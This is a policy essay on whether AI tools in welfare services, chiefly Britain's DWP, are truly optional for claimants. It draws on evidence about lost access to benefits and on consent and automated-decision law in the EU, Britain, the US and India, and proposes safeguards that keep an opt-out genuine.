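Someone who only wants a payment date is better off hearing it at once from the platform, and her call no longer delays anyone else's. But the deflection figure doesn't distinguish a caller who got what she needed from one who gave up. Someone who hears that the answer is on GOV.UK, has no internet at home and puts the phone down counts as deflected. If she hangs up before joining the queue for an adviser, her call doesn't lengthen the average wait either. DWP could learn more by checking how many deflected callers ring back within a week.

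Callers can ask for a human. Two passages in the record say anyone who wishes to can do so, but a third adds "if they have any additional needs", which might exclude a caller who simply prefers a person. The record also doesn't state that callers hear about this option from the software, and the Australian opt-out showed that an option is of little use to people who don't know about it.

DWP is now buying a successor under a contract worth up to £23.4 million (Horton, 2026, *DWP goes shopping for AI to handle benefit calls*). The notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists both a better experience for callers and "operational efficiencies" as expected benefits. These aims conflict when a caller wants to speak to an adviser but sending them to a website would be cheaper.

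### What happens when help becomes harder to get

The best evidence on what happens when a human service shrinks comes from the United States, where the Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, compared areas whose nearest office closed with areas whose nearest office closed several years later. If the timing of the closures was effectively random, as their evidence suggests, the closures caused any difference between the areas.

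Applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving the benefit fell by 16%. The effect lasted at least two years and was largest among people with little education, low past earnings and moderately severe conditions. The offices did not decide who was ill enough to qualify, so the fall came from people not applying.

Some economists had argued that a little hassle is useful because people who don't really need help won't bother to apply. If they were right, those who still applied should have been more likely to qualify. In fact the ratio of recipients to applicants fell to

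(1 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93

of its earlier level. The closures had discouraged people who would have qualified more than people who wouldn't.

Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the fall in applications to longer drives and 54% to crowding at neighbouring offices, where walk-in waits grew by 4.8 minutes and processing times by 3.4 days. The rest came from other difficulties of switching offices. People on the margin of applying behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100, so the £10 an hour in the example above may be far too low. The crowding also discouraged people whose own office had stayed open. Similarly, if a jobcentre loses advisers because some claimants like an AI tool, claimants who never chose the tool could suffer.

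The researchers estimated that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved. That result depends on accepting the government's view of who deserves the benefit. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closures produce a net gain.

People can lose benefits when they must report to the state through a single digital channel. From June 2018 Arkansas required people aged 30 to 49 on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, to work 20 hours a week, do another approved activity or prove that they were exempt. They had to report every month on a website. By early 2019 the state had removed 18,000 adults, most of whom had never filed a report. A federal judge stopped the scheme in April 2019.

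Sommers, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, surveyed people with low incomes before, during and after the work requirement. They compared 30-to-49-year-olds in Arkansas with other age groups there and with people in three other states. Coverage in the target group fell by 13.2 percentage points in 2018 relative to the others, and employment didn't rise. More than 95% of the group already met the requirement or should have been exempt, so most people who lost their insurance probably lost it for failing to report rather than for breaking the rule.

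Only 11.3% of Arkansans surveyed said they would like to report through a website on a computer, which was the only method until the state added a phone line in December 2018. But the most popular choice was a smartphone, at 32.6%, followed by a phone call, at 27.8%. Many people were therefore happy to report digitally, and the harm came from the lack of other methods. The survey had a response rate of only 15% and could not link individual losses of coverage to the reporting rule. More evidence may come soon, because work requirements for Medicaid are due to start across the country as early as 2027, according to *The role of nonfinancial factors*, an article on official forecasts of insurance coverage.

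In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the government tried to stop theft from its subsidised food programme by requiring households to confirm their identity with a biometric check, usually a fingerprint, when they collected their food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the reforms using a large experiment that randomly selected which areas got the checks first, and natural experiments based on later changes. They found that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

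Other researchers think this makes the reforms sound better than they were. In a reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze et al. called the team's public summary of its findings misleading. They argued that a short-lived "reconciliation", when the state used the new records to adjust supplies to ration shops, did not change their diagnosis of "pain without gain". The dispute is mainly about the benefits of the reforms. The finding that people entitled to food went without it is more relevant to a claimant weighing up a digital tool.

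None of these studies involved an AI tool that people could refuse. Arkansas and Jharkhand made their systems compulsory, and people could lose their benefits over a missed report or a failed check. A claimant who declines a CV assistant keeps her payment, so those losses are a poor guide to how many people would suffer from refusing one. AI may also make it easier for claimants to learn what they need to do, which the Arkansas website didn't, for example by explaining a letter in plain language or in the claimant's own language.

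The office closures are a closer match, because they left the benefit unchanged and made help harder to get. They show that small obstacles, including a few extra minutes of waiting, can deter people from claiming money they are entitled to. If refusing an AI tool meant similar delays, some claimants would probably use the tool, and others would go without help. A department that counts only people who use the tool or visit an office would have no record of the second group.

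### Claimants who can't manage the digital service

In 2025 Amnesty International published *Too Much Technology, Not Enough Empathy*, a report on technology in the British benefits system. Researchers questioned 783 people for it between October 2024 and January 2025. In its press release, Amnesty said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses systems that push people with disabilities, poor health or few digital skills into "bureaucratic limbo". One claimant, who described herself as "quite illiterate", couldn't open the letters that DWP sent to her phone and couldn't afford an iPad, so she rang instead.

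An earlier Amnesty report used the same research, according to JURIST's *UK use of AI in digital welfare system sparks human rights concerns* (2025). In it, 52% of claimants reported difficulty accessing social security support, and 64% of welfare advisers said information about Universal Credit was hard to get. Advisers mostly meet people who have run into trouble, so their answers probably overstate how often the system fails. The research also had no comparison with claimants who dealt only with people, and much of it describes the online benefits system in general, not AI.

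It is good evidence about the kinds of problems claimants face, and other work supports it. Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa (2024), in *Precarious Experiences*, surveyed Universal Credit claimants online and interviewed 11 of them. They point out that people who need income-related benefits often have trouble getting online. A claimant in that position needs the human service, and if it slows down, she can't switch to the tool to escape the wait.

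DWP does let people claim Universal Credit by phone. It interviewed 30 people who had done so for *Qualitative research with Universal Credit telephone claimants* (DWP, 2023), partly to find out what support they would need to move online. That may have helped some of them, but it also treats the phone as something claimants should eventually stop using.

### When the digital service fails

On the night of 26 November 2026, DWP detected the cyber-attack that took Universal Credit offline. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reported that 8.4 million claimants could not reach their online journals. The department's statement, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (DWP, 2026), advised anyone who needed an unavailable service to "try again later" and didn't mention the jobcentres and phone lines, which stayed open.

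Regular payments continued that week, but people who had just lost a job still had to start a claim, and people whose hours had changed had to report it. Claimants who kept the evidence of their job search in the journal couldn't get to it. For all of them, the only part of the service still working was an official with a phone and the authority to record information.

That makes the human service valuable even to claimants who never normally use it, but it can replace the digital one only if it has staff to spare. DWP answers about 170,000 calls on a typical working day. If 2% of Universal Credit claimants had rung on a single day of the outage, they would have made another 168,000. A department that cuts its phone staff to match normal demand can't answer that many extra calls, and neither can an AI assistant that depends on the systems that have failed.

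DWP had planned for an attack. A year earlier Wylie had told MPs that in an emergency the department would protect payments before "some of our advisory processes". Those are the right priorities, but they imply that a claimant who relies on a digital adviser may be among the first to lose help.

### People who are better off with software

The digital service is easier for many claimants. In Britain, 85% of people who claim a new state pension do so online, and most participants in Australia's online employment service preferred it to seeing someone in person. But preferences vary with the task. Only about a third of people who ring to claim PIP accept DWP's offer of an online form.

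A human service can also shut people out. The committee heard about a deaf claimant whom DWP kept asking, through the online journal, to make a phone call. The claimant kept replying that this was impossible. A text chatbot would suit this person far better than a helpline, however short the queue.

Some people find officials intimidating. Barbara Bennett, who runs the jobcentre network, told MPs that a jobcentre may not be the best place for some people to have a conversation about work. A claimant who is ashamed of a debt or afraid of her coach might ask an AI a question she would never ask him. DWP has responded to this problem by opening 111 youth hubs in places such as libraries and trying out coaches in GP surgeries. So a fear of jobcentres is a reason to offer claimants AI, but also a reason to offer them a person somewhere else.

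The strongest argument for automation is that it can improve the human service. Child maintenance staff now spend more time on complicated calls because the portal handles simple ones. The department's record of *Urgent Journal Messages* (DWP) describes another DWP system, which flags journal messages that suggest a risk of harm so that staff can answer them sooner. In the jobcentre example, this is the version in which the authority keeps its 12 advisers and nobody has to wait.

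The evidence DWP asks for will partly determine whether it keeps enough of them. It is testing caseworkers who guide people through a PIP claim from start to finish. Schofield thinks the idea is "definitely worth doing", but says he must prove the business case before he can extend it. He also told the committee that no economic model had ever shown that a first jobcentre meeting should last 50 minutes instead of 30, and DWP shortened it after informal feedback from staff. If DWP requires proof before adding human help but not before cutting it, the human service will tend to shrink even when nobody intends to push claimants towards the software.

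## What the law says about consent given to a public authority

A benefits department that calls an AI tool optional might later decide to make it compulsory. In Europe, whether the law would prevent this depends mostly on the department's legal ground for handling claimants' data. If it relies on their consent, it must let them refuse without penalty. If it relies on its public duties instead, it does not need consent, and data protection law does not require it to keep the tool optional.

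### When a "yes" counts as consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since May 2018. Britain kept a version of it, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. The body that decides why and how to use someone's data, called the "controller", needs one of six legal bases to use it. One is the person's consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The controller has to prove that the consent met these conditions.

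The GDPR opens with recitals, which help courts interpret its rules. Under Recital 42, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 7 GDPR Conditions for consent*, consent is not free if a person "is unable to refuse or withdraw consent without detriment". Recital 43, which appears there and in GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent*, rules out consent where there is "a clear imbalance" between the two sides, particularly when one is a public authority, because free consent is then "unlikely".

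Consent given to a public authority is therefore doubtful, but it can be valid. The European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators that issues guidance on the GDPR, gives the example of a council that offers to email residents about roadworks. Residents who decline can read the same news on the council's website and lose no service, so those who sign up consent freely. GOV.UK Chat, which relies on consent, is similar because its answers come from guidance that anyone can read. DWP would find it harder to defend consent to its own assistant, because it can also stop the claimant's benefit payments.

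An authority that relied on consent would also be unable to use some of the methods that keep people in a service. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about an online lottery run by the company Planet49, that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent. An authority relying on consent therefore could not enrol job seekers by default, as Australia did. In 2020 the same court considered Orange Romania, a phone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents and made anyone who objected sign an extra form. It held that requiring such a form unduly affects the freedom to refuse. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, so an authority that collected consent with a click could not make people telephone to withdraw it.

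### A gambler's consent

An English case has tested whether a person's vulnerability can invalidate their consent. A man known as RTM gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming from 2017, lost money and later sued the company over its cookies and marketing. He had clicked to accept the cookies, and company records showed he had opted in to marketing and ticked the boxes under a new privacy notice. He said he had not read the notice and would have ticked the boxes only to make it go away.

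In January 2025 the High Court ruled for him. The judge thought he had wanted the marketing, but held that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose, so his consent was not good enough. On her reasoning, a company with an excellent consent process could still break the law if one customer had an addiction it did not know about.

The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026 in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*. Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A controller must show that the person did something that signified agreement, and that this act was free, specific, informed and unambiguous, judged by what passed between the two sides and the structure of their relationship. It does not have to prove what was in the person's mind. He reasoned that the legislation defines consent as an outward "indication" of someone's wishes, and that no controller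 could comply with a rule that depended on facts it could not know. In argument, the lawyers had given an example of such a fact, a customer who ticks a box because a blackmailer is standing behind him.

The company and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise under which a controller's knowledge of someone's vulnerability would count. Warby rejected this too, but he suggested other ways to protect such people. If someone tells a controller about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his agreement might not be "unambiguous". Using his data might also be unfair, a separate breach, if the controller knew or should have known that something had overborne his will. His suggestions do not bind later courts, but Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026), a law firm's note, warns organisations that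 the remarks may allow a different line of argument.

A claimant who agrees because she wrongly believes that refusing will cost her money does not act voluntarily on Olsaretti's account. Under the judgment's objective test, she can still give valid consent, provided the department told her clearly that she could refuse. But she does not have to prove that she was afraid. A court would consider the standing relationship between the department and people like her, and the department could not defend itself by pointing to one confident claimant who had refused.

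Warby defined that relationship by the status of the parties and the general characteristics of their groups. A person on Universal Credit depends on DWP for her income, has no other benefits office to use and can lose her payment if officials think she has done too little. *Power imbalance*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, tells companies to consider similar features, including how far people rely on a service and whether their financial situation makes it harder to refuse. It concerns websites that charge users who decline personalised advertising, but the reasoning applies readily to benefits. EU regulators have said that consent is valid only if refusing carries no risk of significant negative consequences, such as substantial extra costs, and the Court of Appeal counted this statement among the most helpful guidance. A claimant who had to pay bus fares and spend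 hours at a jobcentre because she declined an AI tool could cite it to argue that consent under those conditions isn't valid.

It is less clear which group a court would consider. DWP also pays pensioners, who do not have to search for work and have little to fear from refusing to use a chatbot. If the court considered everyone who deals with DWP, it might find the imbalance less serious than if it considered only people who face sanctions. Warby also pointed out that not everything a public authority does involves a clear imbalance of power.

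The test may change because RTM has appealed. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), the judges granted permission for part of the appeal in September 2026. RTM's first ground is that consent has a subjective element, but it is not certain that the permission covers this ground.

### Why departments rarely ask for consent

Most authorities avoid these difficulties by not asking for consent. Another of the six legal bases lets a controller process data without consent when this is necessary for a task in the public interest or for the use of its official powers. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), the French data protection regulator's guidance on collecting data to train AI, sets out two conditions for using this basis. A legal text must give the authority the task, and the use of the data must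 help it carry out that task in a relevant and appropriate way.

Work Hub relies on this basis, so its statement that users can choose is a policy promise, not a condition of lawful processing. DWP could delete the statement and go on handling the same data on the same basis. If a work coach made the site a required task, the rule that people must be able to refuse consent without detriment would not protect the claimant, because DWP never asked for her consent.

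A department can honestly rely on a legal basis other than consent. The Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations not to rely on consent if they can't offer people a genuine choice, and gives public authorities as an example. A department would mislead people more by asking for consent and using their data even if they refused than by never asking. The problem arises when claimants read "you can choose" and assume that this choice is legally guaranteed.

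Data can probably be "necessary" to an optional service, even though DWP manages well with claimants who never use the service. British courts take "necessary" to mean reasonably necessary rather than indispensable, and once someone opens a CV builder, the site can't help her without processing her CV. Later uses of the data are harder to justify. DWP does not need to show a coach someone's saved searches to improve her CV, so it would have to justify that as part of another task, such as checking whether she has met her commitments.

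It would then have to satisfy the principle of purpose limitation, which forbids a controller from collecting data for one purpose and using it for an incompatible one. The phrase "any of our purposes" in Work Hub's policy is hard to reconcile with this principle, because the purposes are supposed to be specified when the data is collected. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists some new purposes that always count as compatible, including the detection of crime. That could cover suspected benefit fraud, but not a failure to apply for enough jobs, which isn't a crime.

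English law sometimes holds an authority to a promise. In 1999 judges stopped a health authority from closing the home where it had told Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, that she could live for the rest of her life. A claimant could argue that DWP's statement about choice gave her a similar "legitimate expectation". The claimant's case would be weaker than Coughlan's, because the health authority had made a specific promise to a handful of people, and courts usually let governments change general policies for good reasons. She would also have to go to court promptly, and within three months at most.

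### Objecting to the use of data

If an authority uses a claimant's data for a public task without asking for her consent, she has no consent to withdraw, but she can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. She must give reasons that relate to her own situation, and the authority must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests.

Suppose a claimant has used a job site for months and learns that her coach can now see the vacancies she saved. She moved to escape a violent partner, and the vacancies would reveal her new town, so she objects. The department normally has a month to respond, and she can ask it to restrict its use of the records while it decides. It might reply that it has to check job searches, and she could answer that it can do so from documents that don't show where she lives. A woman who merely dislikes a coach reading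 her searches would have a weaker case, since her reason would apply to everyone.

Even if the claimant wins, the department only has to stop using those records. It does not have to give her an appointment with a person, extend her deadlines or accept less proof that she has looked for work. She also has no right to object if the department can show that it is processing the data to meet a legal obligation and not just to perform a public task.

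If the department ignores her, she can complain. Since June 2026 British organisations have had to provide a way to complain about their use of data and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. She can then go to the Information Commissioner's Office or to court.

A disabled claimant has a stronger right under the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. This could mean letting someone who can't use a website report her job search by phone. Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends partly on cost and practicality. The duty is to make the service accessible, so the department could also meet it by improving the website.

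### Decisions that software makes

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cutting off a benefit clearly has such an effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions that a law allows with suitable safeguards. The last exception is the one that matters for benefits, because a parliament can pass a law allowing automated decisions about them.

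An authority could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people would have had no protection, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated. The court also read the article as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

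Later that month Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling in a case about jobseekers. The country's public employment service had developed a system that estimated each person's chances of finding work and sorted people into groups, which affected the support they got. A lower court had found no automated decision because a counsellor had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the counsellor's formal authority did not show how much the score had determined the outcome.

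The same reasoning would help a claimant whose official nearly always follows an AI recommendation. It would not help someone whose coach took a dislike to her for refusing a chatbot, because a person would be making the decisions about her. It is also unclear whether picking out a claim for review, as DWP's new model does, affects a claimant seriously enough to count. A review may end with no change, but she may also have to spend weeks collecting documents, with her payments at risk if she fails to send them.

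British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, and the law they apply has since changed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. Article 22 barred a controller from leaving a significant decision to software unless an exception applied. The new rules generally allow it if the controller tells the person about the decision and lets them make their case, ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, so people claiming disability benefits keep more of the old protection.

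The new rules apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Clicking "approve" without looking should not count as meaningful, but ministers can make regulations about what does. Officials with heavy caseloads may have time only to glance at the screen, and if the regulations counted a glance as meaningful, the safeguards would cover few decisions.

The change matters less for benefits than for banks or employers. The Social Security Act 1998 already let DWP use computers to make benefit decisions, so DWP could rely on the old exception for decisions authorised by law. The more serious weakness for a claimant is that a human gets involved only if she asks, and by then the software has made its decision and her payment may have stopped.

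### The EU's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, regulates the systems themselves. It applies to benefits offices in the EU but not to DWP's services in Britain.

Article 5 bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether or not the authority intended the distortion. The recitals mention people in extreme poverty, so the ban would protect some claimants.

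An AI assistant that used a penniless man's fear of eviction to push him into a dangerous job could fall under the ban. An ordinary chatbot would not, even if claimants felt they had to use it, because the pressure would come from their coach and the sanction rules rather than from the software.

The Act treats some other systems as high-risk, which authorities may use subject to certain requirements. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that this class includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. The Act also covers systems used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A CV assistant does not belong in this class. If the authority fed the assistant's logs into a system that recommended which payments to cut, that second system would be high-risk, but the person typing her work history into the assistant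 would see no difference.

An authority that uses a high-risk AI system for benefit decisions must keep it under human oversight, assess its impact on fundamental rights and tell people that it is using the system on them. Someone harmed by such a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions in which a human took part. A claimant whose caseworker relied on a risk score could therefore learn that the score existed and how it affected the outcome, but could not insist that the caseworker decide without it.

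Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date for benefit systems to 2 December 2027. It cites delays in the technical standards that companies need for compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had so far published one standard.

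Authorities that already use such systems have longer to comply. The Act will apply to a system put into service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make all their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that launched a system in November 2027 and did not change its design would have more than two and a half years to comply.

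The amending regulation did not change the right to an explanation, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a claimant who asks for an explanation might be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but this rule does not entitle a claimant to deal with a person instead.

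### Conditions on benefits in the United States

American law treats consent given to a public authority as a constitutional question, and the leading case concerns a caseworker's home visit. Barbara James, a mother in the Bronx, received welfare for herself and her young son. In 1969 a caseworker wrote that she would visit their flat. James offered to supply any relevant information but refused the home visit, and New York ended her payments.

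In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against James. Justice Blackmun wrote that the home visit was not forced or compelled, because refusing it was not a crime. He observed that if "consent to the visitation is withheld, no visitation takes place", and the aid then stops. He compared James to a taxpayer who loses a deduction after declining to show the receipts for it. The Court therefore held that the visit was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, and added that it would have been reasonable even if it had been one.

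Blackmun's argument works only if losing the payment does not count as pressure. The comparison with the taxpayer makes this seem more plausible than it is, because a person who loses a deduction still has the rest of his income, while James was losing the money she and her son lived on. On Olsaretti's account, she had no acceptable alternative. Justice Douglas, dissenting, asked whether the government could use its generosity to "buy up" constitutional rights, and doubted that the Court would have treated a rich farmer who received subsidies the same way.

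Douglas was appealing to the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Under this doctrine, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, even if it is free to withhold that benefit. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), South Carolina had refused unemployment benefit to Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist who would not work on Saturdays. The Supreme Court held that the state had forced her to choose between her religion and her benefit, and that this burdened her religious freedom much as a fine for Saturday worship would have.

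The doctrine is hard to reconcile with *Wyman*, and later courts have tended to do so by asking how intrusive the condition is. A 2011 Florida law required every applicant for cash welfare to take a drug test. Of the 4,046 applicants tested, 108 tested positive. Another applicant, Luis Lebron, refused the test and sued. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 2014 and rejected the argument that applicants had validly consented by signing a consent form, because they had signed it to get the benefit.

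The doctrine would give most people little help in refusing an AI tool, because it protects only rights that the Constitution already contains, and there is no constitutional right to be served by a human. Someone with a religious objection to the technology could cite *Sherbert*. An app that searched the contents of a claimant's phone would be closer to Florida's drug test than to the caseworker's visit in *Wyman*. A chatbot that asked about a claimant's work history would raise neither problem, and under *Wyman* a state could probably make using it a condition of payment.

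Americans have better protection when a payment is about to stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that before a state ends welfare recipients' aid, it must give them a hearing where they can speak in person to an impartial decision maker. The Court reasoned that someone who wrongly loses her only income may have nothing to live on while she waits for an appeal. In 1976 it declined to extend this rule to disability benefits, for which a hearing after the payments stop can be enough.

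For a short time, federal rules also included an opt-out from AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies are run, issued a memorandum on AI that affects people's rights, including AI that decides who can get government benefits. Agencies had to let people opt out in favour of a human alternative "where practicable". The opt-out had to be prominent and accessible, and the office stressed its importance where a service would be harder to get without an alternative. The opt-out did not apply to AI used only to detect fraud, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive it.

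Agencies had until December 2024 to comply. In April 2025, after a change of president, a new memorandum replaced the old one and dropped the opt-out, so the right to choose a human from the start lasted about four months. The new memorandum kept a requirement that people affected by important AI decisions have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Neither memorandum bound the states, which run unemployment insurance and Medicaid, so neither would have helped the people in Michigan or Arkansas.

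### Identity checks in India

India's Supreme Court had to decide whether the state could make welfare conditional on a technology that began as voluntary. Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government began issuing it in 2010 and described it as voluntary. As officials started to demand it for benefits, the Court ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for not having an Aadhaar number. Parliament then passed the Aadhaar Act 2016. Section 7 allowed the government to require anyone claiming a centrally funded benefit to provide the number and have their identity checked against it.

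K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, led the challenge. In September 2018 the Court upheld Section 7 by four votes to one. The majority accepted that the scheme interfered with privacy but thought the interference small and justified, because the scheme helped poor people receive food and money that others had been stealing. The majority also limited Section 7 to welfare benefits and struck down rules requiring people to link their bank accounts and mobile phones to the number.

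The challengers argued that fingerprint checks fail, especially for manual workers and old people, and that people who fail them go without benefits. The majority cited a government figure that 99.76% of checks succeed, and reasoned that scrapping the system would harm many people for the sake of a few. The remaining 0.24% would be 2.4 million people in a population of a billion. To protect them, the Court relied on the government's assurance that it would not refuse anyone a benefit because of a failed check and would accept other proof of identity.

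Muralidharan and his colleagues found that reforms in Jharkhand had excluded people. Those reforms began before the judgment, but the finding is a reason to doubt that ration shops always honour such an assurance. Justice Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the whole Act, because he thought that people's dignity and rights should not depend on algorithms or probabilities.

The Court allowed children whose parents had enrolled them to leave the system when they turned 18, reasoning that they had never agreed to join. Most adults had enrolled themselves and could not leave, although many had enrolled while officials were already asking for the number.

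### What a claimant can insist on

The table compares the rights of a claimant without a disability who would rather not use an AI tool or go through an automated check.

| | Refuse at the start | Have a person decide | Challenge it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Only if the authority relies on consent | Yes, unless a law allows software to decide | Object, complain or sue; ask for an explanation of high-risk AI |
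| Britain | Only if the authority relies on consent | On request, once software has decided alone | Object, complain or sue; appeal to a tribunal |
| United States | No general right since April 2025 | At a hearing before welfare stops; otherwise "when appropriate" | Appeal |
| India | No, for identity checks on welfare benefits | No such right in the Aadhaar judgment | Show other proof of identity; complain |

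European claimants are worse off than they appear in the first column, because the authorities that pay benefits seldom rely on consent. In practice, claimants have a right to object to the use of their data and, in cases covered by Article 22, a right to a human decision. An American on welfare has fewer rights over her data than a claimant in Britain, but she can usually put her case to a person while she is still being paid.

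A claimant who simply prefers people to software has no enforceable right to deal with a person in any of these systems. The British duty to make reasonable adjustments comes closest to giving her one, but she would have to show that she is disabled and that the tool puts her at a substantial disadvantage.

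## Safeguards that make an opt-out real

Data protection law rarely gives claimants a right to deal with a person, so an AI tool stays optional only if the authority or a parliament adds rules of its own. No single rule removes every pressure to use the tool. Even if refusing carries no penalty, a claimant may use it because she would otherwise wait three weeks to see an official, or because she doesn't know she can ring a well-staffed helpline.

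### A rule that refusing can't affect a payment

The simplest protection against a penalty is a published rule that refusing or giving up a tool has no effect on a claimant's money. In Britain the rule would have to bind work coaches as well as decision makers, because a coach can turn a suggestion into a required task. The rule might read: "You do not have to use this assistant. Your work coach cannot make it one of your tasks, ask why you don't use it or hold it against you." If DWP also printed this in the claimant commitment, a claimant could show it to a coach who didn't know about the rule.

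Universal Jobmatch had part of such a rule. It let claimants deny advisers access to their accounts, but did nothing to help those who did so with the harder task of proving they were looking for work.

American rules on research with prisoners are more thorough. A prisoner may join a drug trial because he hopes it will improve his chances with the parole board, which decides on early release. Since 1978 a federal regulation, now numbered 45 CFR 46.305, has required an ethics board to make sure, before a study begins, that parole boards will not take participation into account. Each prisoner must also be told clearly, in advance, that taking part will have no effect on his parole, so that he does not fear a penalty for refusing.

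The regulation also stops parole boards from rewarding volunteers. If a benefits rule only banned coaches from punishing refusal, coaches could still favour people who used the tool, for instance by accepting a shorter job search from them. Claimants who refused would then be worse off than those who used it.

Two other parts of the American rules would suit a benefits office. The advantages of taking part must not be so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that a prisoner can no longer weigh the risks properly. The ethics board must also include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison. A benefits authority could likewise give claimants seats on the body that approves a new tool.

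The regulation covers only research that the US health department carries out or funds, and it relies heavily on assurances. The research institution certifies that its ethics board has done its job, but a certificate can't show whether a parole board member took a prisoner's participation into account. Work coaches would also find it harder to disregard a claimant's use of AI than parole boards find it to disregard participation in research. Whether a prisoner tested a vaccine has little to do with whether he is safe to release, but an AI assistant's log of job applications bears directly on what the coach has to check.

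### Keeping the tool's records away from sanctions

A separation rule keeps a claimant's use or refusal of a tool out of decisions about her payments. An instruction to ignore this information is a weak version, because a coach who has seen that a claimant didn't use the tool can't forget it. In a stronger version, the software stops coaches and decision makers from opening the records, and it logs any attempt. Having another organisation hold the records, as with GOV.UK Chat, is stronger still.

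The rule has to hide a claimant's refusal to use the assistant as well as what she tells it. On Universal Jobmatch, an adviser who couldn't read a claimant's account could still see that she had refused permission. A coach's screen should look the same whether the claimant uses the assistant every day or has never opened it. The department could still learn how well the tool works from anonymous statistics. It might also need an exception for emergencies, such as a user who threatens suicide, but it would have to define the exception narrowly, because a clause as broad as Work Hub's "any of our purposes" would cancel the rule.

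Even a clear rule can fail if nobody builds it into the software, as happened with Australia's unlawful cancellations. The law gave officials discretion to spare a job seeker who had no reasonable excuse, but the computer cancelled the payment as soon as officials recorded the job seeker's failure. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the employment department's policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new law. Brookes, in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, reports that outside lawyers alerted the department in September 2023, ten months before it paused the cancellations. A department could similarly announce a separation rule without changing any coach's access.

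### Claimants who want to show their record

Some claimants will want their coach to see the log because it is the best proof they have. Forbidding them to show it would make their lives harder for the sake of other people. But if they are allowed to show it, coaches can draw conclusions about everyone who doesn't.

Suppose five claimants use an assistant, and their logs record 40, 35, 30, 20 and 10 hours of job search. If none shows a log, their coach assumes that each searched for the average of 27 hours. The three with at least 30 hours gain by showing theirs. The coach then assumes that the other two averaged 15 hours, so the claimant with 20 hours shows hers too, and the coach can tell that the last log shows few hours. Economists call this unravelling. A sixth claimant, who searched for 40 hours by calling at shops and has no log, looks the same to the coach as the one who searched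 for 10.

When few claimants use the tool, a coach can't infer much from a missing log. As more people use it, those who refuse come under more suspicion, even though no official has looked at anything without permission.

Unravelling happens only if a better log earns more credit. If the coach required evidence of, say, six suitable applications a fortnight, in any form, a claimant with six emails from employers would do as well as one with a log of 50. The assistant could produce a plain list in the same layout as a journal entry, and the claimant could choose whether to share it. The coach would not be allowed to ask for the underlying log or have standing access to it.

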